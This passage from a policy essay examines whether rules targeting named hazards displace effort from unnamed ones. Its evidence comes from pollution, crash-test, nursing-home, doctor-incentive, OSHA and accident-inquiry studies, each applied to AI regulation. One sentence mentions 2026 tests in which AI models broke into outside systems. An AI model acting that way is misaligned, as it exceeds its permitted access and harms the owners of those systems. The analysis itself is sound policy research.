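The untargeted pollutants did not get worse nationally. In the working version's averages, petroleum fell by about two-thirds between 2004 and 2010, compared with 45% for COD, and mercury fell from 0.04 to 0.03. According to the published paper's abstract, however, heavy metals "have not decreased in concentration". In its summary, the American Economic Association claims only that there was no significant improvement at border stations, which fits the working version's figures better.

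So the ignored pollutants did not show the extra improvement at the borders. In the earlier two-hazard example, this corresponds to g near zero, where the two kinds of work are independent. But the method could easily miss displacement, because it detects only displacement that was worse at the borders. If officials everywhere moved inspectors from mercury to COD, mercury pollution would worsen at border and interior stations alike, and the subtraction would cancel the damage.

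The way officials reduced COD suggests why they might have left other pollutants alone. Paper and pulp mills produced about 2.5% of industrial output but 32.6% of industrial COD. Mills that opened between 2006 and 2008 were generally farther from border stations than those that opened between 2003 and 2005, while the distance between new mills and interior stations hardly changed. A leader could improve COD readings at the border by steering this one industry elsewhere, without inspecting any metalworks.

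The University of Chicago's summary *Using Political Incentives to Fight Pollution is Costly and Inefficient* describes a study in which local officials also enforced water rules more heavily on firms that the central government tracked. Those firms became significantly less productive. Untracked firms again continued to pollute, but the summary does not indicate that their pollution increased.

AI hazards are also separable to some extent. A developer can build a filter for questions about pathogens without learning anything about how its chatbot affects a depressed user, much as a province could move a paper mill without touching a smelter. But AI has no equivalent of the COD test, which is cheap and gives a single number at a fixed place. An official who wants to know whether a model makes a biological attack easier has to interpret several imperfect evaluations, many of them run by the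 developer. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a target this hard to measure would draw less effort, unless officials reward developers for having an evaluation rather than for its result.

The next Chinese plan, in 2011, added targets for the omitted pollutants. Regulators can add hazards to a list once they notice they left them out, but in this case monitoring stations were already recording the omitted pollutants. A regulator that collects data only on the hazards it names would have a harder time noticing the others.

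### From the chimney to the river

Air pollution in the United States offers a more direct test of displacement, because a factory that keeps waste out of the air has to put it somewhere. A wet scrubber traps particles by spraying liquid into exhaust gas, which leaves the operator with dirty water. In *Regulation-Induced Pollution Substitution*, Gibson (2019) asked whether plants that had to clean up their air emissions released more into waterways. The 2016 working version cites a power plant that installed scrubbers after lawsuits over air quality and dumped the liquid waste into the Allegheny River.

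Under the Clean Air Act, a single monitor that records pollution over the limit can put a whole county out of compliance. The state must then plan how to reduce the pollution, and it usually sets new conditions for some of the county's plants. Gibson found that plants within about a kilometre of the monitor cut their particle emissions, while those farther away showed no sign of responding. He therefore treated only the nearby plants as regulated and compared them with the rest, using the releases that large plants report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

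The regulated plants reduced their particle emissions to air by 38% and increased their releases to water by 105%. This is the clearest case here of an ignored hazard getting worse.

The percentages make the shift from air to water look larger than it was, because plants' average air emissions were initially roughly six times their water emissions, as Gibson notes. If a plant that released 600 pounds into the air and 100 pounds into water followed the average pattern, it would cut its air emissions by 228 pounds and raise its water emissions by 105, reducing the total by 123 pounds. The rule would do net harm only if a pound in the water was at least 2.2 times as damaging as a pound in the air. That is possible, since some of these chemicals are far more toxic than others, but Gibson does not try to calculate the full damage.

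The estimate is also shaky. Its margin of error runs from a rise of about 6% to one of nearly 300%. It depends as well on how near to a monitor a plant must be to count as regulated. Gibson used 1.07 kilometres, the distance at which the effect on air emissions stopped being statistically significant, and tried four alternatives:

| Cut-off distance | Estimated rise in water releases | Statistically significant? |
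|---|---|---|
| 0.97 km | 65% | No |
| 1.02 km | 90% | Only at the looser 10% level |
| 1.07 km (used in the paper) | 105% | Yes |
| 1.12 km | 72% | No |
| 1.17 km | 46% | No |

Every estimate is positive, but the largest is the one at the chosen distance. In the study's favour, nearby plants that released nothing into the air, and so had no air pollution to clean up, showed almost no change in their water releases. If something else about those neighbourhoods had caused the increase, these plants' water releases should have risen too.

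### Why an earlier study found no such shift

In 2003, Greenstone had looked for the same shift in data on iron and steel plants from 1987 to 1997 and found little sign of it. In counties that exceeded the air limits, the industry's releases into the air fell by about as much as its releases elsewhere. Gibson lists two more studies, one of chlorinated solvents and one of chemical makers, that found no shift caused by air rules. The solvent study found that plants shifted their waste when the price of hazardous disposal changed.

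The choice of industry probably does not explain the disagreement. In Gibson's data, plants in the "primary metals" group increased their water releases by 219%, more than the average plant. But their air emissions fell by only 4%, which is indistinguishable from no change, so it is unclear what waste the air rules would have diverted into the water. The figures for single industries are based on few regulated plants, and Gibson treats the differences between industries as only suggestive.

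The years each study covers could matter more. Changes in the reporting rules made recorded pollution jump sixfold between 1990 and 1991. Gibson left out 1987 to 1991 to avoid mistaking better reporting for more pollution, but Greenstone's data included those years. The jump would distort a comparison between counties only if it affected them differently, but it adds a lot of noise either way.

The biggest known difference between the two studies is which plants they count as regulated. Greenstone compared whole counties. When Gibson did the same with his own data, the increase in water releases disappeared, partly because only about 5% of the yearly plant records from non-compliant counties came from plants he had counted as regulated. If those plants doubled their water releases and the rest didn't change theirs, the county average would rise by about 5%, too little for his county-wide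 test to detect.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because it should also have hidden much of the fall in air emissions, and Greenstone did find a fall. His steel plants may have produced less. A mill that halves its output will usually release less waste into the air, water and land, even if it now puts more into the river per tonne of steel. Greenstone had no data on output, though he found suggestive evidence that emissions per unit of output had declined.

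The EPA reports that iron and steel plants' normalized releases rose steadily between 1993 and 2001 as new or upgraded air-pollution equipment produced residues that needed disposal. This shows that the physical mechanism was real. But Greenstone compared plants in regulated counties with plants elsewhere, and the industry-wide trend could have occurred even if the plants in regulated counties did no worse.

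Gibson's positive result deserves some weight, but not much. He had a better way to identify which plants regulators pressed, and a good reason why county averages would miss them. But his is a single estimate that weakens when the cut-off moves by 50 metres, so it shouldn't outweigh several studies that found no effect.

The disagreement suggests that averages could also mislead in studies of AI developers. If a rule affects only the two or three teams that prepare a model for release, a survey of all safety staff at the company might show no displacement, even though those teams had dropped all their other work. An analyst would need to know which staff the rule affected, and outsiders rarely have that information.

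The mechanism carries over less well to AI. Particles that a scrubber removes still have to go somewhere, but a model's refusal to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't cause a mental health problem. Some AI safeguards do create a different risk as they reduce the first one. A company that scans every conversation for signs of weapons work reads more of its users' private messages, so it may reduce biosecurity risk while increasing the risk to privacy, a hazard the regulator didn't name.

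A fall in output would reduce users' exposure even to hazards that regulators hadn't named. If a new duty delays a model's launch by a month, users are exposed to all its hazards for one month less. This would count as a safety spillover even if the developer did no extra work on the unnamed hazards.

### Shifting pollution to another plant

Gibson also found that companies moved pollution between their own factories. When regulators pressed one plant, emissions to air at the same company's plants in compliant counties rose by about 13% each. This sounds small next to a cut of 38%, but there were many more of those plants. An average affected company had 1.4 regulated plants, each emitting 8,970 pounds of particles beforehand, and 21 others that emitted 717 pounds each. So the company

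- cut 1.4 × 0.38 × 8,970 ≈ 4,772 pounds at its regulated plants, and
- added 21 × 0.13 × 1.4 × 717 ≈ 2,740 pounds elsewhere.

The increase cancelled about 57% of the reduction. *Intrafirm Leakage*, a later study of the American ozone rules, found that such shifts, together with moving plants out of regulated areas, cancelled all of it.

Here the rule misses some of the same hazard it regulates because that part occurs outside its boundary. The hazard gets worse there, but total damage may still fall because compliant counties start with cleaner air and, by Gibson's calculation, have on average about a third as many people as noncompliant ones.

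The nearest equivalent in AI is the size of the model. A developer could put a risky feature into a model below SB 53's computing threshold, where the law does not require the developer to assess catastrophic risk. This is more attractive if the smaller model does the job well. A steelmaker with spare capacity in the next county can make the same steel there, but customers who want the strongest model won't always accept a weaker one.

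### Replacing a listed chemical with an unlisted one

Bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and in the coating of many till receipts, can mimic the hormone oestrogen. After regulators restricted some of its uses, a number of manufacturers switched to bisphenol S, which has a very similar structure but often fell outside the restrictions. Laboratory studies have since raised similar concerns about its effects on hormones, and toxicologists call the switch a "regrettable substitution".

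In such cases, complying with the rule makes the ignored hazard worse. In the multitask model, by contrast, the hazard gets worse because people neglect an unrewarded task. A receipt maker that complies by replacing another bisphenol with bisphenol S may have had no bisphenol S problem before the switch. The switch can happen without anyone moving from one kind of safety work to another, so counting the company's safety staff would not reveal the new hazard.

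The public benefits only if the replacement chemical is safer than the restricted one. Regulators may not know whether it is for years, because unlisted chemicals often get less testing. Regulators can reduce this problem by restricting a whole family of related chemicals, but this may ban some harmless ones.

A narrow legal definition could encourage AI developers to do the same. Since SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, a developer might make users approve each step of a long hacking task. The product could then fall outside that part of the definition, even though a criminal who approves every step does much the same damage. The European cyber item is broader and harder to avoid this way. The risk of such workarounds comes from how a rule describes a hazard, so it would remain even if developers had unlimited staff.

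### The untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. Manufacturers can legally ignore the ratings, but a poor one is bad publicity. By 2012 almost every vehicle earned the top rating, "good", in the institute's long-running moderate overlap test of frontal crashes. Frontal crashes still killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated vehicles, and about a quarter of these crashes involved only a small part of the car's front.

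IIHS therefore added a small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's front end, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Of the first 11 cars tested, all high-end 2012 models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Insurance Journal, 2012). Manufacturers had learned to protect people in the crash that IIHS already tested, but much of that protection did not carry over to a slightly different crash.

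Carmakers responded quickly to the new test. Thirteen manufacturers made structural changes to 97 vehicles, and almost three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to The Day's *IIHS considers adding front passenger protection ratings* (2016). The changes also seem to protect drivers in real crashes. *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* found that a driver of a good-rated vehicle is 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver of a poor-rated one.

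In 2016 IIHS ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had good ratings on the driver's side. Only one did equally well, as IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports. Purdue University's *Front-seat passengers in small SUVs face more injury risk than drivers* gives the individual results:

| Passenger-side result | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Good | Hyundai Tucson (2016) |
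| Acceptable | Buick Encore, Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 (all 2015) |
| Marginal | Nissan Rogue, Subaru Forester (both 2014) |
| Poor | Toyota RAV4 (2015) |

This is strong evidence of concentration. The two sides of a car face almost the same hazard. The companies had already solved it on the left, but six of the seven vehicles still did worse on the right.

These results are much weaker evidence of displacement, because they include no passenger-side test of the same models from before 2012. The RAV4's right side may have been just as weak before Toyota strengthened the left, or even slightly weaker if some of the changes strengthened the whole front of the car. Displacement would mean that manufacturers would have done more for passengers without the driver's test, which seems unlikely because they had done little about small overlap crashes on either side before 2012.

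It also made some sense to concentrate on the driver's side, because every moving car has a driver and the passenger seat is often empty. If someone sits there on one trip in three, strengthening the driver's side protects three times as many people for the same money. But a buyer who saw a "good" rating in an advertisement could easily have assumed that it applied to both front seats.

IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017, and most of the midsize cars in its first group did well. They were a different class from the small SUVs, so comparing the two sets of results does not measure how much manufacturers changed. Manufacturers had also known for more than a year that IIHS was considering the rating, and some may have prepared for it. Even so, the result is consistent with what happened on the driver's side, where 97 redesigns followed the announcement of a test.

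The gap in protection between the two sides of the car counts against the hopeful view that safety work on one AI hazard will spill over to others. An engineer who has strengthened the left side knows nearly everything needed to strengthen the right, so doing so should take little extra design work. The same should be true when an AI developer extends a monitoring system to another harm. Yet most of these manufacturers did not fully extend the protection. Knowledge was evidently not enough without a reason to use it, though strengthening the second side also adds the cost of material to every vehicle sold. Extending a software filter has no such cost per copy, but it causes more wrongful refusals and more alerts for staff to review.

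Car makers know the barrier, speed and angle of a crash test in advance, and can design for exactly that crash. An AI developer that writes its own cyberattack evaluation has at least as much freedom to prepare for it, and can also choose how hard to make it. Car makers have no such control over IIHS tests, because IIHS runs the crashes itself and can test the other side of the car whenever it likes. The AI Office can also evaluate models, and testers need not limit themselves to the four specified risks when looking for what a developer has missed.

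## Health care and workplace safety

Safety work at an AI company depends more on how people spend their time than on equipment built for one job, such as scrubbers or reinforced car bodies. A nursing home or a doctor's surgery is therefore a closer comparison. In a nursing home, the same nurse helps residents to the toilet, gives out medicines and decides whether she has time to talk. If an authority starts checking one of these tasks, the others may get less time, or they may improve because they rely on the same routines.

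Researchers have looked for both effects in American nursing homes, English family doctors' practices and American factories. They found some displacement in the nursing homes and doctors' practices, and the main evidence for spillover in the factories.

### Nursing homes with published scores

In 2002 the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, began publishing ten scores for each nursing home, on matters such as how many residents stayed in bed and how many had bladder or bowel problems. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home once a year and issued a citation for each one that fell below the minimum standard. Most of those aspects had no published score.

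The agency started with six states in April 2002 and extended the scheme to the whole country in November. Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September. Lu took the change in the six states after April and subtracted the change over the same months in states that had no scores yet.

Two of the five published scores that Lu examined improved significantly. For example, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6%. The share who needed help with daily activities did not change significantly, and Lu points out that a resident who has lost the ability to move cannot dress herself, however good the nursing is. Publishing a score evidently does little when the score is very hard to improve.

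Inspectors issued 1.2 more citations per visit in the six states than expected from the comparison. Citations for unpublished aspects of clinical care hardly changed. The increase came from the other two areas, quality of life and administration.

Lu's tentative explanation is that unpublished clinical tasks have much in common with the published ones, so the gains from shared work roughly offset the competition for nurses' time. Quality of life had less in common with the published tasks, so the competition outweighed any such gains. In terms of the earlier two-hazard example, g was near zero for the unpublished clinical tasks and positive for quality of life, under the same policy and with the same staff.

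If the publicity had made inspectors in the six states stricter, they should have found more clinical faults as well, and they didn't. A more serious limit is that only six states had the scores, so a local change in one or two of them could distort the result. The data also end about five months after the scheme began.

*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) also found that published scores improved under the policy while unpublished ones deteriorated. It found no evidence that nursing homes cut staff or other resources that affect quality. The homes seem to have shifted effort within an unchanged budget, which a researcher who counted only nurses would have missed. The same kind of shift could go unnoticed at an AI company if its safety team stayed the same size but its members changed what they worked on.

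Nonprofit homes, about a fifth of Lu's sample, responded to the scores as strongly as commercial ones. Those that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on unpublished aspects of care, perhaps because donors also read the published scores. This is a reason to doubt that a company's stated mission will protect work that no rule requires.

Studies of the same policy can disagree about whether unpublished quality was neglected because they measure different kinds of it. Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009) call the evidence for public reporting mixed. In *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, they studied patients recovering after a hospital stay, using nursing homes' assessment records and hospital insurance claims from 1999 to 2005. A claim shows that a patient went back into hospital, but not whether staff at the nursing home treated her with dignity.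 Research based on clinical records looks mainly at the area where Lu found little change, so it could find no neglect without contradicting Lu.

None of this shows that residents were worse off overall. Lu notes that moving effort towards the published aspects may be a good use of limited resources if those aspects matter most to residents' health.

### Paying family doctors for some activities

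In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which made up to 25% of family doctors' income depend on meeting targets. It had 76 clinical indicators and 70 for organisation and patients' experience, many more than the AI rules contain. A practice earned points according to the share of eligible patients for whom it met each target.

Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, asked whether doctors then neglected care the scheme did not pay for. They started from 428 published indicators of good care and rejected any that another change could have affected, such as new medical evidence or a new way of coding records. That left 42, of which the scheme paid for 23. They tracked all 42 in the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices.

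For each activity they projected the trend from 2000–01 to 2002–03 forward and compared the projection with what doctors did. They left out 2003–04, when doctors knew the targets but could not yet earn anything from them. The figures are percentage points above or below the projection:

| Type of activity | Number | First year of payment (2004–05) | Third year (2006–07) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid measurement, such as checking blood pressure | 17 | +14.5 | +3.9 |
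| Paid prescribing, including flu vaccination | 6 | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Unpaid measurement | 9 | +0.3 (not significant) | −5.6 |
| Unpaid prescribing | 10 | −0.9 (not significant) | −1.7 |

Unpaid care fell behind its earlier trend but did not get worse in absolute terms. The average for unpaid measurement rose by 6.3 points between the first and third years.

The projection may have been too high. The payment scheme did not cover blood glucose tests for patients with high blood pressure, for example. The share of these patients with a recorded test rose from 25% to 46% in two years and was projected to reach 91% by 2006–07, but it reached 78%. A slowdown after such a fast rise is not surprising, with or without a payment scheme.

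Six of the 23 paid activities were also significantly below their projections. For instance, doctors tested the cholesterol of 92.8% of diabetic patients in 2006–07, compared with a projected 96.3%. The scheme seems unlikely to have caused this shortfall, since it paid doctors to do the test, although most practices had already passed the level that earned full payment and had no financial reason to test more patients.

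Doran and colleagues checked their method by using the first two years to predict the third, and the errors were small. But that forecast was one year ahead, while the 2006–07 figures depend on a forecast four years ahead. The scheme also began everywhere at once, so there were no unpaid practices for comparison. Some displacement seems likely, since unpaid activities fell further behind than paid ones, but 5.6 points is probably an overestimate.

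Another objection is that the scheme paid for what doctors already considered important. The AI rules raise the same difficulty. Doran (2011), in *Sad fact widely known*, replied that the four activities with the highest rates before the scheme were not in it. This reply is weak because, in the study's data, the four highest rates are all for avoiding an unsuitable drug, such as a beta blocker for a patient with asthma. A doctor can score 98% on that without giving it special priority. Doran argued more convincingly that if payment had no influence, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for doctors to change their priorities just as the payments began.

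Displacement appeared here only after the first year, which fits poorly with the idea that it should fade as an organisation hires staff and builds shared tools. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices came to focus on patients who brought rewards, and mention that doctors' software displayed reminders about paid activities during consultations. When an organisation builds its tools around the listed tasks, the tools add to the neglect of unlisted ones.

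The improvement in paid activities may also be smaller than it looks. Five of the six largest gains were in recording whether patients smoked. Among patients with asthma, the share with a current record of smoking status rose from 37% in 2002–03 to 85% in 2004–05, but some practices may have already been asking about smoking without recording the answers.

Doran and colleagues also cite earlier research on small groups of patients, which found some first-year spillover to unpaid activities for the same illnesses but none for other illnesses. Similarly, in the nursing homes, unpublished work fared better when it was close to the published work.

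### Factories after a fine

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplace safety in the United States. Its inspectors fine employers who break specific standards, such as those on machine guards or protective equipment. In the 1990s, OSHA had no standard for exertion injuries, the strains that come from lifting, bending and repetitive movement.

Mendeloff and Gray (2005), in *Inside the Black Box*, tested three accounts of what an employer does after a fine:

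- It corrects only the faults that the inspector cited, so only injuries from those hazards fall.
- It tries harder to comply with every standard, so injuries that any standard covers fall.
- The fine surprises managers into paying more attention to safety in general, so injuries that no standard covers fall too.

The researchers combined inspection records with a government survey of injuries that kept manufacturing workers off work between 1992 and 1998. For each type of injury, they estimated how the yearly change in the number of injuries differed between plants fined in that year or the previous three and other plants. They controlled for changes in staff and hours worked, and for industry and year.

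In plants with fewer than 250 workers, a fine was associated with a fall in exertion injuries of 2.6% a year, or about 10% over four years. Injuries from getting caught in equipment, which are most clearly connected to OSHA's standards, did not fall significantly. Together, the five types of injury most closely related to standards fell by about 7% over four years.

Exertion injuries made up about half of the injuries in the full sample, and the five standards-related types made up 29%. For every 100 injuries in that mix, the estimates imply about five fewer exertion injuries and two fewer of the standards-related types. An evaluation that counted only the standards-related types would have missed most of the benefit. This result corresponds to a negative g in the two-hazard example.

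OSHA's one way to reach these injuries was its "general duty" clause, a catch-all requirement it sometimes used against employers whose working practices strained their staff. Some of the apparent spillover could therefore be a response to this clause, which resembles the European code's residual duty. But Mendeloff and Gray consider the clause much weaker than a standard, so it probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

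### Did inspections make managers more attentive?

Mendeloff and Gray favour the third account, but they measured injuries and not managers' attention. Some of their own results fit it badly.

If a fine makes managers careful about everything, injuries from machinery should fall too. The estimate for the caught-in group is a fall of 0.7% a year, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 2% to a small rise, so the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence either way.

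After inspectors cited smaller plants over protective equipment, eye abrasions there fell by about 6% a year, as one would expect if workers started wearing goggles. Exertion injuries also fell, by about 7% a year, although this result barely passes a loose statistical test. If the result is real, employers must have done something broader, because goggles do not prevent back strain.

Citations over electrical wiring, forklift trucks and fire extinguishers had no detectable effect on exertion injuries. If citations worked by giving management a general jolt, their effect should not depend so much on which rule the company broke. A reviewer of the paper suggested an alternative explanation that fits somewhat better. Employers may try to address only the hazards that the standards cover, but use broad methods, such as staff training, that also prevent other injuries. An employer that has to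 teach people to use protective equipment might well cover lifting in the same session.

Mendeloff and Gray treat this as compatible with their account, since the outcome for workers is the same. But the difference matters for predicting what other organisations will do, because spillover through training depends on whether one measure protects against several hazards, while spillover through attention depends on managers having neglected safety before they were fined.

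Some of the exertion injuries may also have gone uncounted rather than been prevented. The survey recorded the type of injury only when a worker stayed at home, so an employer could keep a sore back out of the count by giving the worker lighter duties. Between 1992 and 1998, recorded exertion injuries overall fell by 34% while crushing injuries rose by 3%, which suggests that employers were reclassifying the milder cases. This would bias the comparison only if fines made employers do it more often. Mendeloff and Gray found weak support for that and could not rule it out.

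The choice of plants is another reason for caution. In *The Declining Effects of Osha Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries, 1979–1998*, Mendeloff and Gray estimated that an inspection with a fine reduced injuries by 19% in 1979–85, by 11% in 1987–91 and by a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. The evidence of spillover comes from those last years and from plants with fewer than 250 workers. They chose these plants because their earlier analysis of the same period had found an effect there and none in larger plants. Choosing a group for this reason tends to make an effect look bigger than it is.

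The evidence that inspections can reduce injuries at all is stronger. HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs* describes a 2012 study in *Science*, in which David Levine and colleagues compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 eligible workplaces that were not inspected. Injuries and their costs fell at the inspected workplaces. Because inspections were assigned at random, the result cannot come from inspectors choosing places that were about to improve anyway. The study makes spillover to other injuries more credible but does not show that it happened.

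Attention may not last, either. Mendeloff and Gray's model assigns the same effect to each of the four years after a fine, so it could not reveal a decline. Nursing home inspections are unannounced but follow a roughly predictable schedule. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes responded to inspection with more and better staff, but also by admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging more of them. This behaviour follows the inspection schedule and doesn't suggest a lasting change of outlook.

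The factory study is reasonable evidence that enforcing rules on some hazards can reduce others, but weaker evidence that managers' attention is the reason.

### Which of these conditions hold in an AI company

Displacement appeared in nursing homes where two kinds of work drew on the same staff hours and had little else in common. AI companies fit this condition best in the weeks before a launch. They fit it less well over a year or two, because they can hire more people, which a nursing home on a fixed budget can't.

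When an unnamed task was similar to a named one, the loss was small or absent. Work on ordinary fraud at an AI developer should therefore decline relatively little, because it can share monitoring with work on cyberattacks. Displacement seems most likely for work such as research on whether users become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, which takes months and requires different skills. That research has little in common with work on cyberattacks, just as quality of life in a nursing home has little to do with bladder care. A study that measured only hazards technically similar to the named ones could miss this displacement.

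The leading AI developers mostly don't meet the conditions for spillover through managers' attention. They have far more than 250 employees, and several had safety frameworks before any law required them, so a regulator is less likely to tell their managers something new. The penalty may also matter. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?*, an earlier study of American plants, found that inspections with fines were followed by a 22% drop in injuries over the next few years, while inspections without fines had no apparent effect. This suggests that the AI Office's requests for information would change little by themselves, but a large fine might do more, even at a company that already has a safety department. Small developers look more like the factories where Mendeloff and Gray found spillover, but many fall below SB 53's thresholds.

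Shared tools, such as monitoring and security, can produce spillover even when managers are attentive. But the doctors' software suggests that tools can also have the opposite effect. If a developer's launch checklist covers only the named hazards, staff may gradually stop thinking about the others. The doctors' unpaid work fell behind only after the first year, so seeing no displacement during SB 53's first year would be weak evidence that none will follow.

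The incentives also differ in strength. Family doctors could earn more for each additional patient until they reached the top of the payment scale, and a quarter of their income depended on these payments. The AI rules mostly set a minimum, so a developer that already exceeds it has much less reason to move people away from other work.

Care quality is also easier to measure than rare catastrophic harm. Every practice in the doctors' study tested and treated patients throughout the year, so researchers could see within a few years whether each kind of care had improved. Some unnamed AI hazards, such as harm to users' mental health, are common enough to study in this way if developers release the data. Engineered pandemics and loss of control are too rare. A company could double its work on them without measurably changing the number of disasters, which would probably be zero either way. Researchers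 could then count any increase in harm from unnamed hazards that a rule caused, but they would have to estimate how much the rule reduced the risk of these disasters.

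## What accident inquiries found about overlooked hazards

Reactor accidents and refinery explosions, like engineered pandemics, are too rare for researchers to compare their rates before and after a rule. After a serious accident, governments usually appoint an inquiry. Its members can question engineers and read memos written before the accident, so they learn which hazards people were working on and which they had put aside. Inquiry findings are therefore a more direct record of safety effort than pollution readings or injury counts.

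Two American inquiries found that an industry had worked hard to prevent one kind of accident and had done much less to prevent another. Two British inquiries recommended requiring companies to look for their own hazards, as the residual duty in the European code now does.

### Large and small leaks at Three Mile Island

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its core has to stay under water. In the 1970s, American regulators and designers worried most about a break in one of the large pipes that carry this water. Such a break would drain the reactor too fast for anyone to respond, so designers relied on emergency equipment that starts automatically. A smaller leak develops more slowly, and the outcome may depend on what the operators do.

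On 28 March 1979, a small leak began at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, reconstructed what happened:

1. A relief valve opened, as it should, when the pressure in the cooling system rose. It then stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours.
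2. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed.
3. Emergency pumps started automatically. The operators, who had learned to keep the water in one tank at a set level, feared that the system was overfilling and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
4. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and the heat damaged it severely.

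If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve stuck open. Little radiation got out. The commission expected few or no extra cancers among the two million people living within 50 miles, and judged the worst health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated that the accident cost $1 billion to $2 billion or more.

Engineers had studied large breaks "extensively and diligently" and designed plants around them. According to the commission, this encouraged people to believe that a plant able to survive a large break could survive any smaller one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed the plants, paid too little attention to leaks of this size. Companies applying for a licence had to analyse what would happen if one system failed, but not if two failed independently, so operators did not train for that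 either. The training simulator could not reproduce the conditions they later faced. In the first few minutes of the accident, more than 100 alarms went off, and no instrument showed directly that the cooling water was turning to steam.

The industry had been warned in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they stopped the leak after about 20 minutes. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send operators clear instructions, because the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances. Thirteen months after his memo, the same mistake led to the accident at Three Mile Island. AI developers have also had near misses, including the 2026 tests in which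 models broke into outside systems, and they too could investigate one without passing the lesson to the people who need it.

All this is good evidence that effort was concentrated, but the neglected accident belonged to the hazard that regulators cared about most, since a small leak can uncover the core just as a large one can. An AI developer could do the same with cyberattacks by testing whether its model can carry out one spectacular attack on a power grid while giving little attention to how several small failures might combine.

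The commission also blamed the rules, which had become so complex that companies and the NRC needed "immense efforts" to ensure compliance, and people had come to equate compliance with safety. That sounds like displacement, but the commission did not estimate how many hours compliance took or what engineers would have studied otherwise. Some of its other explanations have little to do with rules. Years of operation without evidence of harm to the public had made people overconfident, and both the industry and the NRC thought much more about equipment than about the people running it. Engineers with those habits might well have neglected small leaks even under a much shorter rulebook. The commission thought it natural to begin by asking what the worst equipment failure could be.

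### Counting injuries at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled while workers were starting it up. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, safety devices released flammable liquid into a drum whose stack opened to the air. The drum and stack also overfilled, and the escaping liquid and gas ignited. The explosions and fire killed 15 people and injured about 180.

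At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) focuses on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety covers accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one worker at a time, while process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many people at once.

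Before the explosion, BP had worked on personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rate. It also used injury rates as its main measure of process safety, and wrongly took the improvement as a sign that it had explosions under control. It tracked some better indicators, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Formal reports also lost detail as they moved up the company, and by the time they reached the head of the refining and marketing division, they no longer gave separate figures for each refinery.

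A company can't replace injury rates with a count of explosions, because explosions are too rare. A refinery with a 1 in 100 chance of a major explosion each year has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If the risk is five times higher, it still has a 60% chance. Managers therefore can't tell much about a refinery's risk from ten years without an explosion, and they have to watch for earlier signs, such as small leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that don't work.

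Explosions at refineries were already a named hazard. OSHA, the American workplace safety regulator, had a process safety management standard, which requires companies handling large amounts of dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and control it. OSHA's main failure was not checking that they did. The Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, which reduced its attention to rare catastrophes. The board's lead investigator told the Arizona Daily Star that in the ten years to 2005, OSHA carried out only nine of the planned inspections meant to enforce the standard in the industries it was targeting, and none were at refineries. Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* mentions one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. The two accounts may count different types of inspection,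 but both show very few.

BP chose to judge the risk of explosions by counting injuries. No rule required this, though the Baker panel noted that BP "was not alone" in doing it. OSHA's policy probably made the choice easier, since a refinery that reduced its injuries also became less likely to be inspected. The Chemical Safety Board put most of the responsibility on BP and, according to CBS News, pointed to years of cost-cutting, including a 25% budget cut soon after BP acquired the refinery. The Baker panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety, but its job was to recommend improvements, not to find the cause of the accident.

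The developer in the two-hazard example knows that it has two separate problems and decides how to divide its effort between them, whereas BP's managers seem to have thought that progress on one problem was progress on both. This kind of neglect can happen even if the two kinds of work don't compete for staff, and hiring more people won't fix it while managers believe the problem is under control. There was also some competition for staff time at BP. The panel found that head office had launched so many well-meant initiatives that refinery staff were overloaded, which may have harmed process safety, but it did not blame work on personal injuries.

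AI developers could repeat BP's mistake when they interpret tests for named hazards. If a model passes its tests for biological weapons and cyberattacks, a board may conclude that the model is safe, although neither test measures how the model affects a suicidal user. Developers can avoid this by reporting on each hazard separately and marking the ones that nobody has measured.

### Disasters that did not happen

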